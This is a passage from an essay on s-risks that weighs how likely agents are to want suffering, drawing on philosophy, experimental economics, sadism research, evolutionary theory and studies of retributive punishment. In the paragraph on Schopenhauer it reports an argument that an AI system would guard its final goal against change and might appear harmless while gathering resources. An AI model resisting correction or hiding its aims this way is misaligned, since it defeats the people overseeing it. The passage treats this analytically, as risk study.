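Accidents can also lead to disaster. If there are many more ways for things to go badly than well, unforeseen effects will usually make things worse, especially when huge numbers of people use advanced technology. Persson and Savulescu argue that a simple mistake might produce hell but could hardly produce paradise. So even though it is extremely unlikely that anyone will design a future to be as bad as possible, hellish futures are not necessarily unlikely.

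Persson and Savulescu also doubt that longtermism will rescue us. MacAskill thinks a set of values could become locked in for a very long time, and that the prospects would be better if those values included concern for future generations. Persson and Savulescu reply that the whole world is unlikely to adopt an abstract ideal about people we will never meet while humans remain so partial. They propose moral enhancement, which means making people less partial, possibly by biological methods.

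Their objection shows that good outcomes can't be inferred from good motives. But much of what they describe is destruction, which is a poor way to produce astronomical suffering. A person who dies painlessly loses something valuable without suffering, and a war that wipes out civilisation also wipes out most of those who could have suffered later. An s-risk requires vast numbers of minds to go on existing in misery. If those minds are digital, somebody has to power and maintain their computers. A factory farm is a better model than a bomb, because it is a complicated system that produces suffering for as long as it works well. Such systems are easy to break, which may offer some protection.

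Wild animals are an exception, because they can go hungry and live bad lives without anyone's effort. If humans spread wildlife to other planets, suffering could continue there for millions of years without further intervention. DiGiovanni notes that people who value untouched nature for its own sake might do this.

MacAskill's argument supports only a claim about the most extreme futures. A future designed to contain as much suffering as possible would presumably be far worse than one where suffering is a by-product, because the designer would choose the most painful use for every resource. If few people want that, the very worst futures are less likely. Less extreme but still terrible futures depend on indifference, partiality and error, which the asymmetry does not rule out.

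### Counting possible goals

DiGiovanni gives an argument that does not depend on human nature, and cites a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in support. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so we cannot assume that a clever agent will want what we want. The counting argument applies this to suffering:

1. Of all the goals an agent could have, most are indifferent to suffering.
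2. A given agent's goal is no more likely to concern suffering than a goal picked at random.
3. So a given agent is probably indifferent to suffering.

An agent might want to make as many paper clips as possible or to find ever larger prime numbers. Suffering would not matter to it either way. DiGiovanni infers that most failed attempts to give an AI system human values are unlikely to produce a system that wants suffering.

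The word "most" is a problem in the first premise. Saying what share of possible goals has some property requires a *probability measure*, a rule that assigns each set of goals a share of the total, and different rules give very different answers. Suppose an agent can care about 1,000 features of the world, one of which is the amount of suffering. The table shows the results of three ways of picking its goal.

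| Rule for picking a goal | Chance that the agent wants more suffering | Chance that it is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one feature at random, then toss a coin to decide whether the agent wants more or less of it | 0.05% | 99.9% |
| For each feature, choose at random between wanting more, wanting less and not caring | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Give each feature a random weight between −1 and 1 | 50% | 0% |

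Under the last rule, no agent is indifferent to suffering, because a random weight has zero chance of being exactly zero. Suffering is only one of a thousand concerns for such an agent, so the agent would seldom give up much to get more of it. But half of these agents would cause suffering whenever they could do so without giving up anything else they want. We can't work out which rule is right from the concept of a goal.

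With infinitely many possible goals, simple counting does not give a definite answer, because the proportion of goals of a given kind can depend on the order in which they are listed. For example, half of the whole numbers are even when listed in their usual order. But if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, and only about a third of the list is even at any point.

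We might give more weight to goals with short descriptions, on the grounds that simple goals are easier to acquire. But how likely a goal seems would then depend on the language used to describe it. "Maximise suffering" is two words in English but would be very long if described in terms of particles. "Minimise suffering" is about as long in either language, so this rule makes cruelty and compassion roughly equally likely. That doesn't fit humans at all if Hume is even approximately right.

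The second premise has a bigger problem, because real agents do not get their goals at random. Evolution and upbringing shape what people want, and training shapes what AI systems want. Most conceivable goals have nothing to do with sugar, yet almost every child wants it because our ancestors needed the energy. Evolution would presumably have shaped the goals of intelligent aliens too. Whether an agent is likely to want suffering therefore depends mainly on whether the process that produced it would favour that goal, rather than on how many other goals it might have had.

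Human goals are far from random. Hume says that no one is absolutely indifferent to the happiness and misery of others, whereas the counting argument would lead us to expect indifference. So the two arguments support the rarity of cruelty for almost opposite reasons. People seldom want suffering because they usually dislike it, while an agent with an arbitrary goal would not want suffering because its goal would have nothing to do with it.

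An agent that pays no attention to suffering cannot want it as an end, so caring how others feel carries its own danger. Hassan observes that compassionate and malicious people, unlike egoists, both take an interest in what others are going through. Florence Nightingale and Caligula both noticed suffering, though she wanted to relieve it and he wanted more of it. An egoist sees other people only as tools or obstacles. The agents worth worrying about in this respect are therefore those whose history has made suffering matter to them in some way.

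The counting argument is therefore most useful as a default. If we know of nothing in an agent's history that would make it care about suffering, indifference is the most reasonable guess. The argument doesn't give a probability, and it is much weaker once we know the agent's origins. An indifferent agent will still cause any amount of suffering that is convenient.

### The argument from usefulness

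How often suffering is convenient depends on what it can do for an agent. The argument from usefulness concludes that it can rarely do much:

1. Power, resources and knowledge help an agent achieve almost any end.
2. Causing suffering uses up some of these and usually gives nothing back.
3. So an agent that does not want suffering as an end will rarely set out to cause it.

Hassan's discussion of the film *Reservoir Dogs* illustrates how cruelty for its own sake can interfere with other goals. During a robbery, a gangster called Mr Blonde shoots shop staff, apparently for pleasure, which ruins the job and endangers him and his partners. His partners are also willing to kill, but only when someone blocks their escape. They are appalled by him, partly because his cruelty is so wasteful.

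Strictly, the conclusion covers only agents who do not already want suffering, but it also gives some reason to expect that they will not come to want it. If Hassan is right that people can come to enjoy cruelty by using it, fewer people will do so in a world where cruelty is seldom useful. Competition should have a similar effect, since an agent that uses its resources to hurt others has less left to defend itself. DiGiovanni mentions such incentives as a general reason to expect s-risks to be very improbable, because most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards other goals.

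The second premise is false in many situations involving other agents. Pain influences behaviour, so anyone who can inflict it can use it, or the threat of it, to make others obey. DiGiovanni suggests that dictators might also punish rule-breakers excessively to display power.

This makes it hard to combine the argument from usefulness with MacAskill's. He plays down sadism by suggesting that cruel acts partly served to maintain power and signal status. But power is useful for almost any end, so the more of history's cruelty we explain this way, the less plausible it is that causing suffering is useless. If cruel people were mostly after power, suffering is rarer as an end but more useful as a means. If their cruelty was pointless, the reverse is true. The same act therefore can't be evidence both that suffering is rarely an end and that causing it is rarely useful.

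If the first premise is right and knowledge is useful to almost everyone, then almost every advanced civilisation also has a reason to run detailed simulations that might contain suffering creatures. DiGiovanni adds that whoever runs them might leave the suffering in to keep the results accurate or to save time.

A civilisation spread across a galaxy would need an enormous amount of computation, and some of the minds doing this labour might suffer. DiGiovanni thinks it unclear whether anyone could design them to suffer little or not at all. If this is very easy, he argues, an s-risk of this kind is unlikely by default. If it is difficult, some agents may have too little incentive to bother, because the resources required would discourage them from preventing suffering rather than from causing it.

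Finally, the downsides of causing suffering affect what agents do more than what they want. Schopenhauer thought you could convince a malicious man that hurting others would bring greater suffering on himself, but could no more talk him out of his malice than talk a cat out of liking mice. He also thought malice becomes terrible only when combined with reason, since a patient person can do more harm than an impulsive one. DiGiovanni similarly argues that an AI system with a final goal has a strong incentive to keep it, because the system judges any change to itself by its current goals. If such a system wanted suffering, it would have the same reasons as other agents to gather resources first, and might behave harmlessly while doing so.

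Using resources for cruelty also matters less to an agent that has plenty of them. A small kingdom that spent a tenth of its income on torture would soon be vulnerable to its neighbours, but an agent that controlled a galaxy and had no rivals could devote a thousandth of its resources to cruelty with little effect on its other goals. So the argument from usefulness is weakest for the agents who could most easily cause an s-risk.

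### How much the arguments prove together

A *prior* is an estimate of how likely an agent is to want suffering, made before knowing anything about that agent. Together, the three arguments support a low prior for suffering as an unconditional end, but the strength of each argument depends on the agent. The motivational asymmetry is most convincing for humans and agents that resemble us. The counting argument is most convincing when we have no idea where an agent's goals came from, and the argument from usefulness when the agent has rivals and must avoid waste. The three arguments are not independent evidence, so their probabilities should not be multiplied. They partly rely on the same facts and, in the case of cruelty that serves power, they conflict.

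A prior is only a starting point. If we learn that a ruler has people tortured for his amusement, we should change our estimate of what he wants almost completely, however rare such rulers are.

Even a very low prior that an agent wants suffering unconditionally would not limit how much suffering agents cause for other reasons. Some agents want suffering only on a condition, such as guilt, like a father who wants his daughter's murderer to suffer. Others cause it as a means (an interrogator), as a by-product (a factory farmer) or by mistake.

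## How often people want others to suffer, and what evolution predicts

Psychologists and economists have tried to measure how common malice is, mostly by giving people a chance to harm someone who has done nothing to them. In one experiment, most people gave up some of their own money to destroy other people's. But the harms in these studies are small, and people may cause them because they want a stranger to be poorer, or just want something to do, not because they want the stranger to suffer.

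### Killing insects and blasting strangers with noise

*Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) looked for sadism among ordinary students. In the first experiment, 71 psychology students each chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing live pill bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound, and the bugs came in cups labeled with their names (Muffin, Ike and Tootsie). A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, so none died.

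Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill the bugs, and the same number chose to help kill them. The researchers deliberately left out any neutral or pleasant job because they expected most people to take it, so the result doesn't mean that half of all students like killing things. A student who hates cold water and dirty toilets may have chosen the bugs as the least bad option.

The experiment was better suited to testing whether people who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose killing, and they were. Each rise of one standard deviation in the score (a typical amount of variation between people) roughly doubled the odds, after adjusting for gender, fear of bugs and the other three "Dark Tetrad" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Without the adjustment for gender and fear of bugs, the effect was smaller, and chance alone would produce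 one at least that large about 10% of the time. Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who did another job. There was no such difference among low scorers. This is the most direct sign that anyone enjoyed the killing, but it comes from very few people.

In the second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent. Whoever won a round could blast the loser with noise of up to 90 decibels for up to five seconds. The opponent always chose a blast level of zero, so the students had nothing to avenge. Some students could blast the opponent freely, while the other 39 had to earn each blast by counting how often a letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense.

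When blasting took no work, students with higher scores for sadism, psychopathy or narcissism gave stronger blasts. When it required tedious counting, only sadism, of the four dark traits, was associated with doing the counting more often. This result is interesting because someone who does a tedious task to hurt a stranger presumably wants something from it. But when Buckels and colleagues controlled for the other dark traits and gender, the link between sadism and working to hurt someone fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.08), and it fell further short when they left gender out (p = 0.14). These results are not enough to establish their conclusion that only sadists will work for the chance to hurt an innocent person.

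*Sadism* (Foulkes, 2019) reviews other studies in which sadism scores predicted online trolling, cyberbullying and vandalism, even after the researchers controlled for the other dark traits. So the questionnaires measure something real, but they don't measure how many people are sadists. The "sadists" in the two experiments were the students with the highest scores, and some students would have the highest scores even if everyone in the group were kind.

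### Paying to destroy other people's money

Economists use a simpler test, in which people can destroy someone else's money but nobody can profit from doing it. Zizzo and Oswald ran this test with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four (*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, 2001). The players won money by betting. The two whose surnames came first in the alphabet could bet more in each round and received a large gift, so they finished the betting with about £11 on average, while the other two had about £6. Everyone could then pay to destroy, or "burn", the others' money, at prices from 2 to 25 pence per pound.

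In the main set of sessions, 62.5% of the players burned other players' money, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Some of this may have been confusion, since among players who seemed to understand the rules, 67% burned money when given only the standard instructions, compared with 58% when the experimenters also explained the main points aloud. But there was a clear pattern in whose money they burned. Most players burned at least as much from the richest of the others as from anyone else, and players who had received no gift cared whether the others deserved their money. This looks like envy or a sense of unfairness. A player who wants to bring a lucky rival down to his own level would be just as satisfied if the rival didn't mind losing the money.

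Players may also have burned money because they expected others to burn theirs. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo weakened this motive by carrying out only one player's decision, picked at random after everyone had decided, so nobody whose decision took effect could lose money to the others. Almost half still burned money, but about three in four players still considered a person's rank when deciding how much to burn.

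In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove envy as well, using what they called the joy-of-destruction game. Forty students at Tilburg University, in fixed, anonymous pairs, earned money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings. Doing so cost the student nothing and earned them nothing, and both partners could expect to earn the same amount. In the open version, victims could see what their partners had done. In the hidden version, each player also suffered a random loss, so victims usually could not tell how much of the damage was deliberate.

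The students destroyed money in 8.5% of their decisions in the open version and in 39.4% in the hidden one. In both, destruction jumped in the last round, when partners could no longer retaliate. The authors conclude that fear of retaliation held people back in the open version, and that people destroyed money in the hidden version because they enjoyed being nasty. But they admit that some players may have done so because they expected the same from their partners. The 39.4% is also a share of decisions, so a minority of players who destroyed money every round could account for much of it.

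Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, reduced the game to a single decision and made destruction costly. Each player could pay to destroy five times as much of the other's money. According to Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of such games, 10% of players did so in the ordinary version. When there was a chance that the other player would lose the money anyway, 25.8% did, apparently because some people will harm a stranger if they have an excuse.

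Abbink and Herrmann also asked players what they expected the other player to do. Of those who destroyed money, 85.7% in the ordinary version and 56.3% in the version with the excuse expected the other player to destroy theirs. So between 1% and 2% of all players in the ordinary version, and about 11% in the version with the excuse, destroyed money without expecting the other player to do so.

A cleaner way to remove fear is to let only one player do harm. Jeon and Mago describe four experiments of this kind. In one, players could pay to "deactivate" a partner, which wiped out the partner's earnings. Nobody did this when only one player had the power, but 77.8% did when both had it. In a simpler version of the same game, the figures were 4% when one player had the power and about half when both did. The other two experiments found more one-sided harm. In one, 15.5% of players destroyed money.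 In the other, an online study of more than 400 Americans published in 2026, about 11% reduced a stranger's income when they knew nothing about the stranger and the reduction was free.

When researchers remove the fear of attack and most reasons for envy, between 0% and about 15% of people still harm a stranger. This range is more useful than the figures from the earlier games, but it doesn't estimate how many people want others to suffer, because it includes people who were bored or curious and leaves out anyone who would enjoy hurting someone badly but sees no point in taking a few coins.

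Whether people decide alone or in a group also affects how often they choose to harm others. *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with more than ten thousand people, including nationally representative samples of adults. Jeon and Mago report that about 4% chose to destroy money at their own expense when deciding alone, and about 13% when deciding as part of a group. They attribute the rise mainly to people feeling less responsible when nobody could trace the decision to them. When group members had to justify their choices to one another, destruction fell markedly. A survey of individuals could therefore underestimate how much harm the same people would choose to do in a group.

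*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025), the largest summary of this research, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. On average, people destroyed money in 29% of the decisions where they could. The average was 14% in games about cooperation and 60% in "vendetta" games, where players take turns stealing from each other at a cost to themselves. Across individual experimental conditions, the rate ranged from 0% to 88%. The overall average therefore mostly reflects which games researchers ran, and it shouldn't be read as the share of people who are cruel.

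Karakostas and colleagues found, if anything, slightly less destruction in published studies than in unpublished ones, so the high figures are probably not the result of journals preferring shocking findings. They also found more destruction online and in the field than in laboratories, so laboratory settings do not seem to exaggerate how nasty people are.

### What the money games leave out

Jeon and Mago describe the possible motives with a formula, which makes it easier to see what these games can and cannot measure. In a simplified form, a person destroys another's money when

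α + βδ + s + r > c

Here *c* is the cost to the person who destroys the money, and δ is the amount destroyed. The term α is the satisfaction of doing the act at all, and β is the satisfaction from each unit of damage. The term *s* is the satisfaction of changing how the two people compare, for example by closing a gap or pulling ahead, and *r* is the satisfaction of hitting back at someone who has attacked or seems likely to. The joy-of-destruction game is designed to make *s* and *r* as small as possible, so that only α and β can explain the result.

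But α and β do not have to come from malice. A laboratory participant with only one button to press may press it out of boredom, and this would count towards α. Jeon and Mago mention a study in which giving players another activity significantly reduced destruction. Karakostas and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that people just want to be "doing something", but they note that at least one experiment tried to control for this and still found destruction. Boredom also cannot explain why hiding the culprit makes such a difference.

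Another possible motive is the wish to affect other people. In a field experiment with herders in Namibia, 16% of those who destroyed a partner's money had also given more than the median amount to a common fund. This makes more sense if some people enjoy having influence, whether to help or to harm, than if they simply like others to do badly.

Even β is about money rather than feelings. A person could enjoy making someone poorer without caring whether that person is upset. This would be spite in the psychological sense, or competitiveness, but not sadism. The games record only the loss of money, so to tell these motives apart, researchers would have to apply something like the failure test to see whether the player is disappointed to learn that the victim didn't mind.

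The motive also seems easy to remove, while a real desire for other people to suffer would probably be more persistent. When researchers described the money as the group's common property, destruction fell almost to zero. In another study, 22% of players destroyed money, but none did if they had hugged before the game.

All these harms are also tiny. Few people would call losing 80 cents suffering, and someone who takes 80 cents from a stranger for no reason wouldn't necessarily torture him given the chance. People might behave quite differently when the harm is serious, and most of the evidence researchers can ethically collect about serious harm concerns pain that lasts only a moment.

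### Paying to spare a stranger pain

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) had people choose between options that combined different amounts of money for themselves with different numbers of painful electric shocks. The shocks would go either to the person choosing or to an anonymous stranger. People could pay to reduce the pain or earn more by increasing it. Most gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves.

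Researchers who use this task try to make the choices feel real. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025), for example, they matched the strength of the shocks to each participant's own pain scale. They also promised to keep all choices confidential and told participants that one choice, picked at random, would be carried out.

*Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz et al., 2017) replicated the main finding that people would give up a reward to spare others from harm. But its participants were unwilling to accept pain themselves to benefit someone else. So people seem particularly reluctant to hurt a stranger for profit, though they are not selfless in general.

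This is good evidence against the idea that most people like to see others in pain, and it doesn't conflict with the results of the money games. Someone can not mind costing a stranger 80 cents and still give up several times as much to avoid giving that stranger a shock.

We can infer much less about the minority from this task, because it could not identify sadists. The option with more shocks always came with more money, so a participant who kept choosing it might have enjoyed the stranger's pain, or might only have wanted the money and not cared about the pain. To tell these motives apart, the researchers would have had to let people *pay* to give a stranger extra shocks.

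### What sadism questionnaires measure

Foulkes identifies several problems with the questionnaires psychologists use to measure sadism. One is that researchers disagree about what sadism is. They all agree that it involves enjoying other people's suffering, but some also count cruelty that serves to dominate others. Foulkes prefers the narrower definition, partly because a person who hurts others to gain power may enjoy the power, which makes the two motives hard to separate. The difference matters a great deal for estimating s-risks, because a person who wants others to suffer, unlike one who wants obedience, has no reason to stop once they obey.

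People who are not sadists could also answer "yes" to many of the questions. The questionnaire in the bug experiment includes the statement "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people", which Foulkes thinks has more to do with controlling one's temper. Another item is about having humiliated people to keep them in line, which could be about dominance. A different scale includes an item about knowing how to hurt someone with words alone. Nearly everyone knows how, including people who would never do it. Another item on that scale is about feeling excited when watching a fist fight, and a boxing fan might agree with it while hoping nobody gets hurt.

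Other statements, such as "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment", are much harder to explain away. But even a perfectly clear question can measure a rare trait poorly, because some people misread it, answer carelessly or say yes as a joke. Suppose that 10 people in every 1,000 enjoy hurting others and all of them admit it. If only 3% of the remaining 990 agree by mistake or as a joke, that adds about 30 more. The survey estimate would then be 4% when the true figure is 1%, and three in four of the people counted as sadists would not be sadists. Real sadists who lie would lower the estimate.

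Foulkes notes that sadism varies continuously in the population, from enjoying someone's embarrassment to enjoying torture, so the share of people who count as sadists depends on where we draw the line. It might include almost everyone if laughing at a pompous colleague's mistake is enough, and hardly anyone if the test is enjoying a stranger's agony. Only people near the extreme end of the scale seem likely to want an s-risk.

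Surveys about sex give some of the highest figures. Foulkes cites a study of 367 men aged 40 to 79 in which 21.8% reported sexual fantasies about causing pain, and another of 1,040 adults in which 5.5% had engaged in sadistic sexual behaviour at least once. But people who act on such interests usually do so with a willing partner, and often as part of a subculture with its own rules about consent. Many would stop at once if they thought the partner was really suffering. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how many people want to hurt someone who does not want to be hurt.

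The measurements show fairly consistently that most ordinary people avoid hurting strangers and will give up money to do so. They are much less informative about the small group who might want severe suffering for its own sake. Nothing in them suggests that this group is large, but we can't tell from them whether it is one person in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

### Why evolution should make costly cruelty rare

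Evolutionary theory gives a separate reason to expect that few creatures will go to much trouble to harm others. Unlike experiments on students, it should apply to any species that evolved by natural selection, including any intelligent aliens. It concerns what biologists call spite, which is harming others in a way that also harms oneself.

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours behaviour that affects others. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if

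*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Costs and benefits are changes in the number of offspring that each can expect to have over its lifetime. If *r* is ½, as it is for full siblings, the benefit must be more than twice the cost.

A harmful act has a negative benefit. If the victim loses *h* offspring, then *b* = −*h*, and the rule becomes

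−*rh* > *c*

Since *h* and *c* are both positive, this can be true only if *r* is negative. The size of *r* multiplied by the harm must then be greater than the cost.

Relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures how much more likely another individual is to carry the same gene than an average member of the population, not whether the two share an ancestor. Someone with an average chance of carrying the gene has a relatedness of zero, so someone with a lower chance has a negative relatedness.

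In a population of limited size, a randomly chosen partner falls slightly below zero. Imagine *N* individuals who all compete with one another. Because relatedness is measured from the average, one individual's relatedness to all *N* members, including itself, must add up to zero. Its relatedness to itself is 1, so its relatedness to the other *N* − 1 must add up to −1. That makes it −1/(*N* − 1) for each of them. Putting this into the rule gives

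*h* > (*N* − 1)*c*

In a population of 100, relatedness to a random partner is −1/99, so selection favors harming that partner only if the harm is more than 99 times the actor's own loss.

A simple example gives the same answer. Suppose 100 birds would normally raise ten chicks each, or 1,000 in all. One bird gives up a chick of its own to destroy some of a neighbour's, so it raises only nine. A gene for this behaviour can spread only if nine is above the new average, so the total must fall below 900. The attacker's own loss brings the total to 999, so the neighbour would have to lose more than 99 chicks, but it has only ten. Even if the attacker destroyed the whole brood, the gene would spread only if the attacker gave up less than about a tenth of a chick.

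Hurting one rival helps all the others. In a population of 100, the attacker alone bears all the losses from attacking but shares the benefit with 98 bystanders. Attacking becomes less worthwhile as the population grows.

| Number of competitors, including the attacker | Relatedness to a random partner | How many times the cost the harm must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1/4 | 4 |
| 20 | −1/19 | 19 |
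| 100 | −1/99 | 99 |
| 10,000 | −1/9,999 | 9,999 |

### When harming others can pay

The table also shows when spite should be more common. If only two individuals compete for something, only their relative success matters, so an attack benefits the attacker whenever it hurts the rival more. Two princes with a claim to the same throne are roughly in this position. What matters is how many individuals compete with one another, which may be very different from how many live together. If young people from a village of 30 find partners and land across a whole region, the village is effectively part of a much larger population.

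This may help explain the results of the money games. When two strangers play against each other, the experiment looks like a contest with a single rival. In Abbink and Herrmann's game, a player could destroy five times as much of the other player's money as they spent. Hamilton's condition would favor doing so in a population of up to five but strongly disfavor it in a population of 100. People who instinctively treat the other player as their only competitor might destroy money even though they will never compete with that person for anything that matters. Such games might then exaggerate how spiteful people are in a large society.

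The Namibian experiment fits the idea that local competition encourages harm. Jeon and Mago report that 40% of herders from areas with poor grazing destroyed a partner's money, compared with 23% from areas with better grazing. Among herders who did not expect an attack, the figures were 22% and 7%. This evidence is only suggestive, since hardship might make people harsher for other reasons, but the two groups were similar in politics and culture.

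Spite can also evolve in a large population if attackers can pick out victims who are especially unlikely to share their genes. Some bacteria burst and release a poison that kills competing strains, while close relatives of the dead cell are immune and take over the space. In the parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum*, some larvae become sterile soldiers that kill less closely related larvae inside the same caterpillar, which leaves more food for the soldiers' own siblings.

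These examples also show that biological spite has little to do with wanting others to suffer. A bacterium presumably wants nothing. Selection acts on how an organism affects its rivals' reproduction, and a painless death removes a competitor just as effectively as a painful one, so evolution can favour spite without favouring an interest in how the victim feels.

The attacker gains from most violence in nature, so it isn't spiteful in the biological sense. An animal that drives a rival away from food or a mate is better off, and so is one that bullies others until they give way without a fight. Such violence can evolve under Hamilton's condition because the attacker gains overall. This is also one way sadism might have evolved. If hurting others often brought food or status, a creature that enjoyed hurting them may have done better than one that had to work out the advantages each time.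 The enjoyment could then persist where it no longer brings any advantage, much as people go on enjoying sugar when they have plenty to eat. The psychologist Victor Nell has similarly argued that human cruelty grew out of the rewards of hunting. This explanation is hard to test, but it means that sadism isn't necessarily rare just because biological spite is.

Whether the condition is met also depends heavily on how much the attacker loses. If the attacker loses nothing, any harm to a random competitor meets it, even in a huge population, although the advantage there is so slight that chance will usually outweigh it. So evolution gives us reason to expect that few creatures will make large sacrifices to hurt others, but much less reason to expect them to hold back when they can do it safely and lose little. The students in Abbink and Sadrieh's hidden game also destroyed the most in that situation.

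### Why retaliation evolves more easily

Retaliation can benefit an animal even when it uses up a lot of food, because it can change how others behave in future. Suppose an animal loses three units of food each time a neighbour raids it, and uses one unit each time it counter-attacks. If three counter-attacks prevent more than one raid, the animal ends up with more food than if it hadn't retaliated. This is true whatever the size of the population, because the benefit goes to the animal that retaliates instead of spreading among all its competitors. Such retaliation therefore isn't spite in the biologist's sense when measured over a lifetime, even if it seems to harm the animal at the time.

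Unprovoked attacks don't work in the same way. If an animal attacks its neighbours whatever they do, they gain nothing by leaving it alone and have good reason to fight back. It might frighten them into giving up their food, but then it is attacking to get food. An animal that attacks only those who have wronged it gives everyone else a reason to stay on good terms with it, and it will need to fight less often as its reputation spreads. Abbink and Sadrieh saw this on a small scale in their open game, where players usually retaliated immediately against destruction. After the early rounds, destruction became rare until the last one.

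Retaliation works best when the offender can recognise the retaliator and learn from it, or when others are watching. But if each side thinks the other started it, both will feel justified in hitting back, and both may end up worse off than if neither ever had. The 60% rate of destruction in vendetta games suggests that people fall into this pattern easily.

None of this explains why people would want an offender to *suffer*, since calculating the future benefits of punishment could produce the same behaviour. One possible reason is that calculation is a poor deterrent. Hitting back after a raid won't undo it, so a calculating victim who is unlikely to meet the raider again will let the matter drop. Raiders who know this have little to fear. An angry victim will hit back anyway, and so is more dangerous to attack. It may also help if the anger lasts until the offender has felt the punishment,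 because offenders won't learn from a punishment they don't notice.

If this is right, selection could have given people a desire for someone else's suffering as an end, provided that person has done wrong. That condition is easily met, however. In Abbink and Herrmann's ordinary game, six in seven of the players who paid to destroy a stranger's money believed the stranger was about to do the same to them, though the stranger had not yet done anything.

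## When people think others deserve to suffer

Many people who would never hurt a stranger for no reason think that a murderer ought to suffer, even if his suffering helped nobody. People who hold this view, which philosophers call retributivism, want suffering as an end, but only for the guilty. This wish is much more common than a wish to see just anyone suffer. How dangerous it is depends on whom people consider guilty and how much suffering they think the guilty deserve.

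### Moore's case for deserved suffering

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends retributivism in *Placing Blame* (1997). He starts with judgments about particular crimes and argues that retributivism accounts for them, rather than deriving it from a deeper principle. In *Does suffering suffice?* (2020), Bauer and Poama explain his argument and test parts of it.

One of his cases involves Timothy Chaney, whom an Alaskan court convicted of rape and robbery. Moore changes the facts so that punishing Chaney would do no good. An accident has dampened his sexual and aggressive desires, and he has inherited a lot of money, so he is no longer a danger to anyone. The state could also pretend to punish him without anyone finding out, so it does not need his suffering to deter others. Moore thinks most of us would want the real punishment anyway. If Moore is right, most of us want Chaney's suffering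 as an end.

A critic might dismiss this judgment as vengefulness, so Moore also appeals to guilt. He asks us to imagine being a man who killed his girlfriend because she slipped out of his embrace in her sleep. Moore thinks such a man would rightly feel "guilty unto death", and that this guilt includes the belief that he must suffer.

Victor Tadros, another philosopher of punishment, disagrees with this account of guilt. People may suffer because they recognize that they have done wrong, but he finds it hard to believe that they feel guilty because they think they deserve to suffer. Derek Parfit suggested that we might have to give up the belief that suffering is valuable in itself if that belief turned out to be a by-product of evolution. Anger's usefulness as a deterrent could explain the belief in this way. But mistaken beliefs can still motivate people, so how many people agree with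 Moore matters more for judging s-risks than whether he is right.

### Do people punish for desert or for deterrence?

The psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley studied what people want from punishment by describing crimes to them and varying the details. If people punish because offenders deserve it, their sentences should depend on how serious the crime was. If they punish to deter, the chance of catching the offender should matter too. Suppose a crime earns the offender *g*, the police catch a proportion *p* of offenders, and the penalty is *S*. The penalty deters a calculating offender only if

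*pS* > *g*

so *S* must be greater than *g*/*p*. For a fraud worth £1,000, a fine of just over £2,000 is enough if the police catch half of all fraudsters. If they catch one in twenty, the fine has to exceed £20,000, although the fraud is no more wicked.

In experiments that Carlsmith and Darley ran with the law professor Paul Robinson, people based sentences on the seriousness of the crime and hardly at all on the chance of detection, which would matter if the aim were deterrence. In an earlier study, seriousness also mattered more than the need to keep a dangerous person locked up. Yet many participants said they favoured deterrence.

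There is some evidence of the same pattern outside the West. *Analysis of personal psychological motivation and social psychological motivation of Retaliatory Justice* reports an experiment with Chinese students in which moral outrage led to harsher punishment and concern for deterrence did not. But the attempt to vary how hard the crime was to detect failed because the students knew too little about company accounts, so the result is weak evidence against deterrence as a motive.

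By contrast, *Compensate a little, but punish a lot* found that participants were reluctant to punish a bad person who had received an undeserved benefit, but that those who did punished severely, which it attributes to a wish to deter. However, the penalty needed to deter also wiped out most or all of the ill-gotten gains, so someone who only wanted to take away what the person did not deserve would have chosen much the same penalty.

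Long prison sentences are also an imperfect measure of a wish for suffering, as Bauer and Poama point out. A judge might give a rapist more years than a thief to show how seriously society takes rape, without caring how miserable either is in prison. Bauer and Poama therefore recruited 940 people online and described a rapist, David Chadwick, who has become practically harmless after a head injury and whose sentence will not influence anyone else. He serves ten years in every version of the story, but he is either very happy in prison, neither happy nor unhappy, or very unhappy, and he either tries to make amends or does not. Participants rated how far justice had been done, from 0 to 10.

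| Chadwick's mood in prison | Average rating if he makes no amends | Average rating if he makes amends |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 4.93 | 6.27 |
| Neither | 5.43 | 6.49 |
| Very unhappy | 5.61 | 6.72 |

Making Chadwick very unhappy instead of very happy raised the rating by about 0.6 points, while having him apologise and offer to help victims of abuse raised it by about 1.2. So participants saw some value in his misery, but more in his remorse. This doesn't refute Moore, since Chadwick loses ten years of freedom even when he is happy, and participants may have thought that this was already most of what he deserved.

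When Bauer and Poama asked people about punishment in general, the answers depended heavily on the question. Only 12% mentioned suffering when asked to state the most important aim of punishment in their own words. When choosing from a list of five aims, 24% picked giving offenders what they deserve as the most important, fewer than picked preventing crime (34%) or rehabilitation (27%). But 70% answered above the midpoint of the scale when asked whether criminals deserve to suffer even if nobody benefits. Bauer and Poama warn that some of these people may have assumed that the punishment was already justified on other grounds. Even so, the results suggest that a large share of people see some value in deserved suffering, though few would name it as the main aim of punishment.

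### Paying to punish in secret

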